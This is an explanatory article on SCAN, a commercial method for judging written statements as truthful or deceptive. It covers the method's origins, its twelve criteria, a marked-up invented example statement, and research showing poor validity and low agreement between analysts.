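# Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN): how police came to use an unvalidated test of written statements

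## What is SCAN, and how does an analyst apply it?

Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) is a commercial method for judging from a written account whether its writer is lying. The analyst, who need not meet the writer, reads the account word by word for features that the method's inventor, Avinoam Sapir, associates with truth or deception, such as a missing "I", a crossed-out word, or a "later on" that skips over what happened in between. Sapir has taught the method since the mid-1980s, and police forces, military agencies and intelligence services in many countries have paid for the training. Psychologists who tested SCAN under controlled conditions have not found that it works. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts*, concluded that it had "no empirical support to date" and advised against using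 it in its current form.

Sapir, an Israeli born in 1949, studied psychology and criminology at Bar-Ilan University and took a master's degree in criminology at Tel Aviv University, with a thesis on interrogation in Jewish law. He served in Unit 8200, an electronic-intelligence unit of the Israeli military, and later became a polygraph examiner with the Israeli police. (A polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure and skin response during questioning, and the examiner infers lying from the reactions.) In the mid-1980s he moved to the United States and began to teach SCAN to investigators. These facts come mostly from Sapir's own LinkedIn page and books, as reported by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that looked into SCAN with the South Bend Tribune in 2019. He declined to give an interview.

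The idea for SCAN seems to have come from polygraph testing. According to PVL's *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN)*, the sales page of a New Zealand firm that offers the analysis as a service, Sapir noticed a correlation between polygraph results and features of written statements, and developed the technique from there. PVL is not the best source on the history of a product it sells, and its page dates Sapir's company in Arizona to 1981, some years before he moved to America according to ProPublica. But Bogaard and colleagues also trace the method to his experience with polygraph examinees. If this is right, Sapir compared words with the results of another lie test, whose own accuracy psychologists dispute, rather than with independent knowledge of who had lied. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verbal Lie Detection* that he has never reported a formal test of SCAN.

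Sapir's company, the Laboratory for Scientific Interrogation (LSI) of Phoenix, Arizona, sells SCAN training. In 2013 the basic course cost $600, the advanced workshop $375, and the two together $800, according to LSI's *Statement Analysis Training Opportunity* (2013). Students who complete the training receive a gold-seal certificate in English and Hebrew, with a verse from Deuteronomy about diligent inquiry. ProPublica found that the company's website also offered guidebooks, software, kits, cassette tapes of seminars and computer wallpaper showing a KGB interrogation room. Sapir also sells his analyses of texts by people in the news. ProPublica paid $2.99 for one on the Mueller report, the special counsel's account of the Trump campaign and Russia, and $5 for one on the memoir of James Comey, the former FBI director.

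SCAN is Sapir's method alone, while "statement analysis" is a broader term, though writers often treat the two as synonyms. The Skeptic's Dictionary, a reference site on doubtful claims, quotes a passage from LSI's own website that gives "Statement Analysis" as another name for SCAN. Eric Hunley's *Avinoam Sapir Invented SCAN*, a podcast page friendly to the method, presents statement analysis as something that SCAN inspired. Psychologists also use the term for a German research tradition that began some thirty years before Sapir started teaching. Evidence for or against SCAN therefore does not automatically apply to other ways of analysing a statement.

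### Other verbal methods, and the terms for testing them

Psychologists class SCAN as a form of verbal credibility assessment, which means judging whether an account is true from its words rather than from the speaker's behaviour or bodily signals. In methods of this kind, an assessor checks a statement for a set of criteria, which are features the method counts as signs of truth or deception, and draws a conclusion from the results. Researchers usually compare SCAN with two better-studied methods, Criteria-Based Content Analysis and Reality Monitoring.

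Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) grew out of trials for the sexual abuse of children, where the only evidence is often the child's word against the defendant's. According to Vrij (2015) in *Deception Detection*, the West German Supreme Court heard a small group of experts in 1954 and ruled the next year that courts must call on psychologists in virtually all contested cases of this type. German and Swedish psychologists drew up lists of features that they believed marked credible testimony, and in the late 1980s Günter Köhnken and Max Steller refined these into a formal list of 19, all of which count as signs of truth. Most are hard for a liar to make up, such as a large amount of detail, a setting in place and time, an unexpected complication, or the exact words that somebody spoke. A liar could easily include the others but would prefer to leave them out, for example a remark that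 shows the speaker in a bad light.

In casework, CBCA is one stage of a longer procedure called Statement Validity Analysis. The evaluator studies the case file and then interviews the child in a way that allows a free narrative. After rating the transcript on the 19 criteria, the evaluator works through a checklist of other things that could have raised or lowered the result, such as the child's age or a poor interview. Vrij found that CBCA had an average accuracy of 71% across 24 laboratory studies. Criminal courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accept the full assessments as evidence, although nobody knows how accurate they are in real cases. Vrij considers even the laboratory figure too low for the criminal standard of proof.

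Reality Monitoring (RM) is based on a 1981 theory of memory by the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. They argued that people acquire memories of real events through the senses, so these memories include sights, sounds and smells, along with a place and a time. Memories of imagined events have an internal source and contain more traces of thinking. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues give the example of a person who works out that they must have been wearing a coat because the night was so cold. Deception researchers turned the theory into a coding scheme by assuming that a lie is the recollection of an imagined event. The coder treats sensory, spatial and temporal details as signs that the statement is true. Reviews put RM's accuracy at around 70%, according to *Strong, but Wrong*, a study of police officers' and lay people's beliefs about the signs of lying. Researchers like RM because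 coders can learn it in a few hours, but Vrij and colleagues know of no practitioners who use it.

To calculate a figure like 70%, a researcher must know, independently of the method being tested, which statements were true. This knowledge is called ground truth. In a laboratory, the experimenter creates it by asking volunteers to describe something that happened to them and then to invent something that did not. In real police cases, it is often missing or doubtful because the investigators may never have learned what happened.

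The figure also has to exceed the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would give. When half the statements are false, a coin toss gets 50% of them right. But if only one statement in five is false, somebody who calls every statement true scores 80% without reading any of them.

Reliability is the degree to which different analysts reach the same result on the same statement. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, which for SCAN is whether a statement is true or deceptive. A test can be reliable without being valid. Two analysts who count the crossed-out words in a statement will agree almost perfectly, but their agreement does not show whether liars cross out more words than honest people. An unreliable test, however, cannot be very valid. When two analysts reach opposite verdicts on one statement, at least one of them is wrong, so a method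 that often produces such disagreements cannot be accurate for its users as a group.

### From the open question to the report

LSI's website, as quoted by ProPublica, reduces SCAN to three steps: give the subject a pen and paper, ask for a written version of what happened, and "Analyze the statement and solve the case."

The investigator makes a deliberately broad request, asking a suspect, a witness or an alleged victim to write down "everything that happened" during a certain period. This is usually the period when the crime occurred, according to Brent Snook's description of the technique in Blue Line, a Canadian magazine for police. Sapir calls the result a "pure version" of the facts, meaning that it contains no one else's words. The investigator does not interrupt or prompt and, according to Vrij, is not present while the person writes. The writer alone therefore decides where to begin,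 whom to mention and what to skip. The investigator also tells the writer not to cross anything out, and the analyst will later hold any crossing-out against the writer.

Investigators sometimes use a questionnaire instead of a blank page. After Sandra Hernandez disappeared in Elkhart, Indiana, in March 1992, police gave a suspect, Ricky Joyner, a nine-page questionnaire. They asked him to write what he did that day from beginning to end, and they also asked him directly whether he had caused her to become missing. LSI promotes its own questionnaires. In 2019, ProPublica found that LSI's website suggested faxing one to a hundred people at once and then reviewing the replies "in less than an hour".

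The analyst marks up a copy of the handwritten statement. Students on the course learn to circle every pronoun and to colour passages in blue, green, purple, yellow, orange and pink. ProPublica obtained the colour key from the Washington State Department of Fish and Wildlife, which had bought training. Yellow marks information that seems unimportant, such as "Brushed my teeth", and pink marks missing time or missing information, such as "Later on" or "I don't remember". The analyst doesn't need to know anything about the writer or the case. Sapir prefers it that way because he says outside knowledge might contaminate the analysis. He compares the task to a Sudoku in which every word has to fit with every other.

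The analyst then writes a report describing which criteria are present or absent and bases a conclusion on them. SCAN has no total score, no rule for weighing one criterion against another, and no fixed official list of criteria. Goormans and colleagues (2022), in *SCANning for truth*, surveyed 35 practitioners and 13 scholars and found that the practitioners applied an incomplete, personalised version of the method.

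The analyst may finish with questions for a later interview about the passages where the marks cluster, or with a verdict on whether the writer is telling the truth. In its reply to ProPublica, LSI leaned towards the first use. The company wrote that SCAN's purpose is to clear the innocent, and that physical evidence, which SCAN had helped to locate, or a freely given confession ultimately solved each case.

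In a typed, two-page report, the Elkhart detective called Joyner's answers "deceptive" and those of a second suspect, who had filled in the same questionnaire, "truthful". Joyner had written "went home" instead of "I went home", which the detective took as a signal of deception in itself. Joyner had also written "a girlfriend" where the detective expected "my girlfriend". The detective also noted that Joyner's handwriting was larger and more spread out in the last two lines of the answer than in the seven before. Asked why the police should believe him, Joyner had written that he had nothing to hide, and the detective observed that this was not the same as saying he had not lied. The remarks about "I" and "my" are ordinary SCAN. The remark about handwriting matches none of the criteria that researchers later identified, so either the detective had learned to look at handwriting elsewhere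 or the method, as he knew it, allowed it. Hernandez was later found dead, and a court convicted Joyner of her murder, partly on other evidence that ProPublica and the Tribune have called questionable.

### The twelve criteria

The criteria are scattered throughout Sapir's manual, so anyone who wants to test SCAN must first decide what they are. Bogaard and several co-workers did this in 2014 by examining analysts' work on sexual abuse cases. They found that 12 criteria accounted for most of it, and that these largely matched a list in Vrij's 2008 textbook. The definitions in the table follow the appendix to Bogaard's manuscript of the 2016 study.

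| Criterion | What the analyst looks for | Sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of allegations | The writer directly denies the act: "I did not…" | Truth |
| Social introduction | The writer introduces people unambiguously, usually by role and name: "My wife, Susan" | Truth |
| Structure of the statement | About 20% of the text leads up to the event, 50% describes it and 30% tells what happened afterwards | Truth |
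| Emotions | The writer mentions feelings after the main event, not before it | Truth |
| Objective and subjective time | The amount of text keeps pace with the clock, at three or four lines per hour when the writer describes one day | Truth |
| First person singular, past tense | The writer keeps to the form "I went" | Truth |
| Pronouns | The writer uses "I", "my", "he" and the like wherever a reader would expect them | Truth |
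| Change in language | The writer switches terms, for instance from "knife" to "blade", and nothing in the events justifies it | Deception |
| Spontaneous corrections | The writer corrects the text, despite the instruction not to cross anything out | Deception |
| Lack of conviction or memory | The writer is vague ("I think", "I guess") or admits to having forgotten something | Deception |
| Out-of-sequence or extraneous information | The writer includes material that seems strange, irrelevant or without meaning for the reader | Deception |
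| Missing information | Phrases such as "after a while" or "shortly thereafter" suggest a gap, especially in the main event | Deception |

The word "truth" in the last column is a little misleading. For nearly all of the seven criteria marked this way, the analyst reads a departure as a sign of deception, so they work as tests that an honest writer has to pass. A writer who calls his car "the car" and never "my car" may be distancing himself from the story. A writer who shifts out of the past tense may lack commitment to it. Emotions count towards truth or deception depending on where they appear in the statement. In the appendix, "when he was gone, I felt disgusted with myself" counts towards truth because it follows the event, while an opening that says Saturday was strange and the writer was frightened counts towards deception.

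Other definitions depend on the analyst's judgement. Information is extraneous if it is strange or irrelevant, and the appendix adds only that this depends on the statement. A change in language is innocent if the events justify it. Sapir asks for special care with words for family members, people, communication, transport and weapons, but according to Bogaard and colleagues he does not explain in his manual what counts as a justification. His own practice does little to clarify this. He counted 20 uses of "left" and one of "departed" in Comey's memoir, and called the scene where "departed" appears "quite likely to be deceptive". In a footnote he gave the rule that a ratio of three to one means likely deception and four to one means definite deception. He cited no source for these numbers, and under his rule a ratio of 20 to one should have meant definite deception, not "quite likely".

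### An invented statement, marked up

The statement below is invented, and every criterion applies to some part of it. A hardware shop has lost an evening's takings. The manager has asked the assistant who closed up to write down everything that happened, from the start of the shift until the assistant heard of the loss.

1. I reached the shop at four and fed the cat.
2. My manager, Carol, told me to close up that night.
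3. I was worried, because I had not done it before.
4. Dave and I served customers and put out the paint.
5. At eight Dave left and I locked the front door.
6. I counted the cash from the till, £640 in all.
7. After a while it went in the safe, I think.
8. Left at (ten, crossed out) nine and drove the car straight back home.
9. Next morning Carol spoke to me about the missing money.
10. I felt sick, because I would never steal from her.

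An analyst who applied the twelve definitions literally could mark it like this.

| Criterion | What the analyst finds | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of allegations | "I would never steal" in line 10, but nowhere "I did not take the money" | A sign of truth is missing |
| Social introduction | Carol has a role and a name, Dave only a name | Truth for Carol, deception for Dave |
| Structure of the statement | 50% before the event, 20% during, 30% after | Deception |
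| Emotions | "Worried" in line 3, before the event; "felt sick" in line 10, after it | One sign each way |
| Objective and subjective time | Seven lines for the five hours from four to nine | Deception |
| First person singular, past tense | "I reached", "I counted"; but "it went" in line 7 and a bare "Left" in line 8 | Truth, except where "I" drops out |
| Pronouns | "The car", never "my car" | Deception |
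| Change in language | "Told" becomes "spoke"; "cash" becomes "money" | Deception, unless justified |
| Spontaneous corrections | The crossed-out "ten" in line 8 | Deception |
| Lack of conviction or memory | "I think" in line 7 | Deception |
| Out-of-sequence or extraneous information | The cat in line 1 | Deception |
| Missing information | "After a while" in line 7, in the middle of the event | Deception |

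Analysts could disagree about several of these marks. One might accept the change from "cash" to "money" because the cash has gone missing by then, while another would call the change unjustified. The cat may be extraneous, or it may be part of the job and so part of the "everything that happened" that the manager asked for.

The structure of the statement looks more objective, because the analyst can calculate it. Each line has ten words, not counting the crossed-out one, so counting lines gives the same result as counting words. Suppose the event is the handling of the takings, in lines 6 and 7. Of the ten lines, five come before the event (50%), two describe it (20%) and three come after (30%). SCAN's ideal for ten lines is two before, five during and three after. The event is 30 percentage points too short and the lead-up 30 points too long, which counts against the assistant.

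But the division depends on where the analyst decides the event begins and ends. If the event covers all of closing up, from locking the door in line 5 to driving home in line 8, the division becomes 40%, 40% and 20%. If the manager also suspects that somebody took money from the till while the shop was open, the event starts in line 4 and the division is 30%, 50% and 20%, which is close to the ideal. The definition in the appendix gives no rule for placing these boundaries and no limit on how far a truthful statement may differ from the ideal.

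The pace of the statement raises another difficulty. At three or four lines per hour, the five hours from four to nine should take up 15 to 20 lines, but the assistant used seven. (The number of lines also depends on the size of the handwriting.) If the assistant rewrote the statement at exactly the expected pace, the four hours before closing would take 12 to 16 lines and the hour of the event three or four. The lead-up would then be four times as long as the event, whereas the structure criterion calls for an event two and a half times as long as the lead-up. A writer who keeps an even pace can satisfy both criteria only if the event lasted two and a half times as long as everything described before it. An analyst can answer that the expected pace is only an average and that a truthful writer uses more lines per hour for the important part. That may well be true, but then the analyst has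 to decide when one criterion overrides the other.

A coder using RM on the same page would ignore the crossed-out "ten", the missing "I" and Dave's missing role. The coder would note the times (four, eight, nine, the next morning) and the places (the till, the front door, the safe), but would find hardly anything that the assistant saw, heard or smelled.

A SCAN analyst can use these marks to reach a verdict or to plan an interview. For a verdict, the analyst could write a report much like the one from Elkhart, citing ten or so signs of deception and a few signs of truth, with no rule for weighing them against each other. For an interview, the obvious place to start is line 7, where the gap in time, the "I think" and the missing "I" are all in one sentence. The analyst would suggest asking the assistant who put the money in the safe, what happened between the counting and that moment, and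 where Dave was by then.

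## Why should these word choices mark a lie?

A missing "I" or a crossed-out word is evidence of lying only if liars produce it more often than honest people do. Sapir believes they do, based on his experience with polygraph examinees. But Bogaard and colleagues point out that he offers no theory of why liars and honest people should differ on his criteria, and Vrij and colleagues add that SCAN's users have never offered one either. Travis Marsh, a captain in an Indiana sheriff's department who had used SCAN for almost 20 years, said in ProPublica's report that he could not explain how it works. He called it "a faith-based system because you can't see behind the curtain".

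Outsiders have tried to supply a rationale. Vrij inferred from the criteria that SCAN rests at least partly on the assumption that liars are motivated to choose words that fit what they know but hide their guilt. This fits the criteria about things the writer left out, of which there are at least four, but it fits others badly. For example, a liar who weighs every word should be less likely than an honest writer to slip from "knife" to "blade". In *SCAN as an investigative tool* (2015), Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke describe a different assumption, that accounts of real experiences are livelier and more concrete than imagined ones. This is close to the reasoning behind RM, but none of the twelve SCAN criteria measures how lively or concrete a statement is.

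In *SCAN Revisited Through Linguistic Psychoanalysis*, Komel, Šterk and colleagues in Slovenia make a more ambitious attempt. They try to ground maxims from Sapir's workshop guidebook, such as "A truthful statement reflects reality" and "The subject is dead, the statement is alive", in the linguistics of Ferdinand de Saussure and the psychoanalysis of Jacques Lacan. They also argue that it would be futile to judge SCAN by empirical tests, because Sapir's original theory has no place for them. But a detective who types "deceptive" at the end of a report has made a claim about what happened, and evidence can contradict it.

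Sapir and his followers do give reasons for individual criteria. *Detecting Deception by Analyzing Written Statements in Korean* (Kang and Lee, 2014) collects several of them. In these explanations, a husband who stops writing "my wife" and starts writing "this woman" has distanced himself from her, a crossing-out shows the strain of hiding something, and an irrelevant remark fills the gap where the writer left something out. These reasons are plausible, but plausible reasons are easy to find after the fact. One of the paper's examples is a man who claimed insurance money for a fall. He wrote that he got very nervous while climbing a stack of boxes because they were beginning to move. A SCAN analyst would consider the emotion misplaced because fear should come after the fall, but people on a moving stack of boxes are usually afraid before they fall.

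Research could disprove the rationales behind CBCA and RM. If liars struggle to invent some features and avoid others that sound suspicious, true accounts should score higher on both parts of CBCA's list. Researchers have found more support for the first idea than the second. Vrij and colleagues report the results as *d*, the gap between the average scores of truth tellers and liars, measured in standard deviations. The average *d* for the features that are hard to invent was 0.29 in adults and 0.42 in children, compared with 0.13 and 0.19 for the features that liars avoid. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen truth teller outscores a randomly chosen liar about 54% of the time.

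Most liars change one part of a true story rather than invent a whole event, which is also a problem for RM's assumption that a lie is an imagined event. The rest of their story should be as rich in detail as an honest account. In one experiment, truth tellers and liars went on the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer never asked about the purpose, so the liars could describe everything they did truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the truth tellers. Researchers could compare this result with RM's prediction and correct the theory. They now think that liars hold back partly because they want to keep their stories simple.

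### The same words, read both ways

SCAN and CBCA conflict directly over corrections and gaps in memory. Two lines from the hardware shop assistant's statement show how.

The first line is "Left at (ten, crossed out) nine and drove the car straight back home." A SCAN analyst counts the crossing-out as a sign of deception. Under CBCA it is a sign of truth, because a liar who wants to seem sure of the story would avoid visible corrections. The second line is "After a while it went in the safe, I think." A SCAN analyst takes "I think" as a lack of conviction, which points to deception. A CBCA assessor would count it in the assistant's favor, because liars prefer not to admit uncertainty, which they believe sounds suspicious.

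SCAN writers are told not to cross anything out, while a child in a CBCA interview may correct a story freely. A defender of SCAN could therefore say that the two kinds of correction are not quite the same. But an honest writer who notices a wrong time must either disobey the instruction or leave an error in a police statement, and it is not obvious why choosing accuracy should count as a mark of lying. This defence also doesn't apply to the phrase "I think".

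Vrij reads the research as supporting only CBCA's side of this dispute, and a 2016 US government review of interrogation methods reached the same conclusion. The support is modest, and the *d* values of 0.13 and 0.19 are averages over all the features that liars supposedly avoid, of which corrections are only one. In Bogaard and colleagues' experiment, 117 students each wrote one true and one invented account of a bad experience. Corrections appeared in 56.4% of the true accounts and 58.1% of the invented ones, a difference of two students. Vague or forgetful passages appeared in 18.8% and 16.4%, a difference of about three. Bogaard and colleagues argue that only one of the two interpretations can be correct, and that CBCA's deserves preference because CBCA as a whole has the better record. But the interpretations could both be wrong as general rules, and neither helped distinguish true accounts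 from invented ones in their sample.

The two methods also differ on extraneous details, such as the assistant's mention of having "fed the cat". According to Vrij, such details count towards truth in CBCA and towards deception in SCAN.

The researched methods look for particular types of detail, including what the writer saw or heard. Bogaard and colleagues criticise SCAN for ignoring them, though Vrij and colleagues write that the SCAN criteria in general use do cover time and place. SCAN still has no criterion for sensory detail or for the total amount of detail. The amount of detail has some of the best support of any verbal sign. Vrij counted 29 studies that measured it, and truth tellers gave significantly more detail than liars in 22 of them and significantly less in none.

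### Three of Sapir's rules

The criterion on changes in language was the only one that was significantly more common in the accounts Bogaard's students invented. Sapir holds that when a writer uses a new word for the same thing, something has changed in the writer's mind. Because his manual does not define which changes are justified, Bogaard and colleagues had to count every change as a sign of deceit. Their result therefore cannot show that analysts can tell which changes indicate deceit and which are justified.

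Sapir's published sample analyses suggest that he demands a very strong justification for a change of wording. In his analysis of Comey's memoir, he called the author's switching between "laptop" and "computer" for the same machine an unjustified change that might indicate deception. A laptop is a computer, and many writers alternate between such words to avoid repetition. He applied similar scrutiny to the first page of the Mueller report, which says that the FBI investigated "whether" members of the Trump campaign were coordinating with the Russian government. Because the sentence lacks "or not", Sapir concluded that the FBI seemed already to be concentrating on one option. As ProPublica noted, a grammarian would call "or not" redundant there.

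The ratio rule that Sapir applied to Comey's "left" and "departed" has unsourced thresholds of three to one for likely deception and four to one for definite deception. An honest author who prefers "left" but writes "departed" one time in ten would be expected to reach nine to one after ten uses, which the rule classifies as definite deception. In a short police statement, four uses of "left" and one of "departed" are enough for the same result. A writer who used each word ten times would pass, despite switching words far more often. To justify the thresholds, Sapir would need passages whose truth he knew independently, and a count showing that passages with the rarer word were false more often than the others. He has published no such evidence.

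The third rule concerns sexual abuse, not lying. In 2010 Bogaard, who was studying SCAN for her doctorate, attended a workshop that Sapir gave in Ghent, Belgium. She told ProPublica that Sapir claimed people who mention opening and closing doors, of a house or a car, were sexually abused when they were younger. "I couldn't believe my ears," she said. Sapir has also made the claim in writing, explaining that the abuse starts when the door opens and ends when it closes.

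Doors are in almost every account of a day. The shop assistant locked one in line 5 because that is part of closing a shop. The rule is informative only if people who were abused as children mention doors much more often than everyone else. As an illustration, assume that one writer in ten was abused as a child. If half of all writers mention a door, whether or not they were abused, then one in ten of those who mention a door was abused, and the analyst has learned nothing. If abuse instead doubled the chance of mentioning a door, from 45% to 90%, then 18% of the writers who mention a door would have been abused. An analyst who followed the rule would still be wrong about more than four in five of them.

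### Other reasons for writing the same thing

If honest people have ordinary reasons for the wording that SCAN penalises, the wording is weak evidence of lying. Kang and Lee tested one such reason, the writer's language. Korean speakers often leave out "I", even at the start of a story. One group of students played a word game and described it truthfully. A second group learned what had happened in the game and wrote about it as if they had been there. Of the 60 statements, 46 had no "I" in the first sentence, and 23 of these were truthful and 23 deceptive. Of the 14 that did contain it, six were truthful and eight deceptive. (These counts give 29 truthful statements and 31 deceptive ones, but each group had 30 students, so one statement was probably counted in the wrong group.) Kang and Lee concluded that the pronoun criterion cannot serve as a guide in Korean, and probably not in other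 languages that drop pronouns.

In that experiment, Koreans wrote in Korean. Some of them would probably carry the habit into English, but Kang and Lee did not test this.

Education is another likely reason for such word choices. Joyner's answer in the Elkhart case began "Went ot work" and continued with "toke shower got dress". He left out "I" throughout, which seems at least as likely to be the habit of a man who found writing difficult as an attempt to distance himself from a particular event. In a 1994 deposition, Joyner's lawyer asked the detective whether a person's command of English could affect the results. The detective said he had struggled with the same question on the course. He compared SCAN to two and two making four, adding, "Why it is I have no idea." The experiments of Bogaard and of Kang and Lee cannot show whether education affects these word choices, since all their writers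 were university students.

Style and trauma are also credible explanations for these word choices. A writer may alternate between "kids" and "children" for variety, and a victim may write "I don't remember" because the event was frightening or happened long ago. Kang and Lee relay a warning about the passage of time, but neither experiment compared writers with different habits of style, or traumatised writers with others. These explanations, like Sapir's own, remain untested for SCAN.

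### When a rule can do without a theory

Some of SCAN's ideas have support from other research. Newman, Pennebaker and two colleagues reported in 2003 that liars used fewer personal pronouns, and Bogaard and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that verbal signs of lying exist. An analyst therefore has some reason to notice a missing "my". But Vrij and colleagues describe a later meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which self-references such as "I" had no relation to deception. In Bogaard's experiment, pronouns met SCAN's standard in 97.4% of the true accounts and the same percentage of the invented ones.

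SCAN also has some basis for treating missing information as a sign of lying. Vrij and colleagues report that liars commonly try to keep their stories simple and avoid incriminating details. But truth tellers never report everything at the first attempt either, since they may misjudge how much the reader wants or fail to recall it. In Bogaard's experiment, phrases that suggest a gap, such as "after a while", appeared in 75% of the true accounts and 67.5% of the invented ones. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to SCAN's prediction.

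A test can work without a theory to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because patients got better. If liars really did write "departed" more often, police could use that fact without understanding it. But a theory would help predict where the rule should stop working. Without one, Sapir would need separate evidence for suspects and victims, for students and poor spellers, and for English and Korean.

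Bogaard asked him for data at the Ghent workshop. By her account, he claimed to have it but said he would not publish it. LSI told ProPublica that SCAN "is being tested every day" when outside investigation confirms what an analyst found in a text. Those confirmations could be valuable evidence if the company also published how often investigation proved the analyst wrong.

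## Do trained analysts agree with one another?

A SCAN result can depend on the analyst, because two analysts can apply the same criteria to the same statement in different ways. AgreeStat, which publishes a handbook on agreement between raters, gives the example of exam grades, which are reliable if they depend only on the candidate's skill and not on who marks the exam.

Disagreement between analysts limits their average accuracy. Suppose two analysts judge the same 100 statements true or deceptive and disagree on 40. One of them is wrong about each of those 40, so even if both are right about the other 60, they make 40 mistakes in 200 verdicts, and their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. In general, if they disagree on a share *d* of the statements, their average accuracy is at most 1 − *d*/2. One analyst could be right every time and the other only 60% of the time, but a police force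 that employed one of them would not know whether it had the more accurate analyst.

Disagreement about individual criteria can also hide a real difference between true and false statements. If, for example, unjustified changes in language occurred in 30% of false statements and 10% of true ones, the gap would be 20 percentage points. If analysts misread one statement in five, either seeing a change that isn't there or missing one that is, they would report changes in 38% of the false statements and 26% of the true ones, a gap of only 12 points. SCAN could therefore perform badly in a test because its criteria are useless, or because analysts apply them too inconsistently for the test to show whether they work.

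### Cohen's kappa

If the two analysts in the last example make their errors independently, they agree on 68% of the statements. That sounds respectable, but people who mark statements at random also agree some of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, named after the American psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of statements on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks the criterion as present. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. If half the statements are false, each analyst in the example reports a change in 32% of all statements. Chance agreement is then 0.32² + 0.68², or about 56%, and kappa is only 0.26.

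The correction matters most when a criterion is nearly always present. Suppose two analysts check whether 100 writers use pronouns as SCAN expects, and each finds that 95 do.

| | Second analyst: criterion met | Second analyst: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: criterion met | 91 | 4 |
| First analyst: not met | 4 | 1 |

The two analysts agree on 92 of the 100 statements. At least one of them objects to the pronouns in nine statements, but both object in only one of those. Because most statements pass, two analysts who each picked five statements at random to fail would still agree on about 90.5. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If the criterion had been present in half the statements, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

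Kappa has its own weakness in such cases, because a single statement can change it substantially. If the two analysts had still failed five statements each but agreed on two failures instead of one, kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37. It is therefore best to report both kappa and the raw percentage.

### Agreement on police statements

In *SCAN is largely driven by 12 criteria* (2013, in print 2014), Bogaard and four co-workers found that analysts relied mostly on twelve criteria. They collected 82 sexual abuse cases in which the Dutch police had applied SCAN. Two independent coders scored which criteria were present in the written statements of victims, suspects and witnesses. The coders also examined the follow-up investigations recommended to the police on the basis of SCAN.

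Agreement between raters was low for most SCAN criteria. Bogaard and her colleagues concluded that SCAN was not developed enough for forensic use. They offered the twelve criteria only as a starting point for research.

A few criteria dominate SCAN, even though its users disagree about how to apply them. Analysts can agree that missing information matters and still disagree about whether a particular sentence leaves any out. In the hardware shop statement, for example, one analyst might read "After a while it went in the safe" as a gap in the story, and another as an ordinary way to skip a few dull minutes.

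Police officers may not notice such disagreements. According to Bogaard's doctoral thesis, *Catching liars by listening carefully* (2017), several police regions tried SCAN and had "overwhelmingly positive" experiences. An analyst who works alone never learns how a colleague would have interpreted the same statement, so an officer can be satisfied with SCAN without any evidence that it is reliable.

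Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke also found little agreement. In the first of two studies in *SCAN as an investigative tool*, police officers trained in SCAN used it to judge four statements, while students and other officers judged them without it. The results showed a lack of validity. The second study tested whether disagreement between raters could explain this. It may, since the raters agreed little about which criteria were present. That explanation would be relatively hopeful for SCAN, because the criteria might still contain some information that more consistent analysts could recover.

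These findings concern the criteria, not the final verdicts. Two analysts might mark different passages of the shop assistant's statement and still both decide that the assistant was lying. But citing a British Home Office study by Nicky Smith, Bogaard, Verschuere and Meijer (2021) write that people who apply SCAN to the same statement often reach different conclusions. Their short article, in *Centre for Policing and Security*, urges a Belgian training centre to stop offering its SCAN course.

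Low agreement also occurs outside SCAN. Lakens (2026) considers high agreement difficult to reach in any coding project, even when researchers only have to identify a scientific paper's main hypothesis. He also describes an interview study in which coders discussed their differences, settled 91% of their initial disagreements and ended with 96% agreement. Police forces could have two SCAN analysts resolve their differences this way, but the analysts might agree because one is more senior or persuasive, and a third might still read the statement differently.

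### Where analysts can part ways

SCAN leaves more room for disagreement than most coding schemes because it has no fixed list of criteria and no standard way of scoring them. Even researchers use different lists. Bogaard and colleagues used 12 criteria, and they report that Nahari, Vrij and Fisher had raters look for 13 in an experiment published in 2012.

Even a numerical criterion can vary between sources. Humintell (2014), a company that trains investigators, compared the proportions that three teachers of statement analysis expect in a truthful account. The last row of the table gives the proportions from Bogaard's description of SCAN.

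| Whose rule | Before the event | The event | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabon | One third | One third | One third |
| Rudacille | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Sapir, according to Humintell | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Sapir, according to Bogaard and colleagues | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Don Rabon's and Rudacille's figures show how little teachers of methods like SCAN agree on what a truthful statement looks like. Rabon would consider an account in three equal parts ideal, while Rudacille would consider the part describing the event about 27 percentage points too short. These figures are not Sapir's, so they are not evidence against SCAN itself.

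The sources for the last two rows both attribute their rule to Sapir, but the versions differ slightly. He may have changed the rule over the years, or one of the sources may be mistaken. SCAN sets no limit on how far a truthful statement may depart from the ideal, so a strict analyst could fail a statement under one version that passes under the other. Students following Humintell's handout also draw an orange box around the incident before they count lines, and the percentages depend on where they draw it, as in the shop assistant's statement.

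Analysts who agree on every mark can still reach opposite verdicts, because SCAN has no rules for weighing its criteria. For example, the shop assistant never wrote "I did not take the money". One analyst might consider this decisive, while another might reply that the manager had only asked for an account of the evening and had not accused anyone.

### High agreement after two hours' training

In their 2016 experiment, Bogaard and colleagues found much higher agreement. One rater, who had completed the three-day SCAN course, scored all 234 student accounts. Three research assistants each scored about a third of them. The trained rater had taught the assistants for two hours, using Sapir's manual and some pages from Vrij's textbook, and they had practised on two statements and discussed the results. None of the raters knew which accounts were true.

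They all used the same list of twelve criteria and the same three-point scale. They scored each sign of truth from 0 (not present) to 2 (strongly present), and each sign of deception from 0 to −2. The average kappa was 0.77 for the true accounts and 0.78 for the invented ones, and no criterion had a kappa below 0.60. Bogaard and colleagues cite a 1977 scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch that classes values between 0.61 and 0.80 as substantial agreement.

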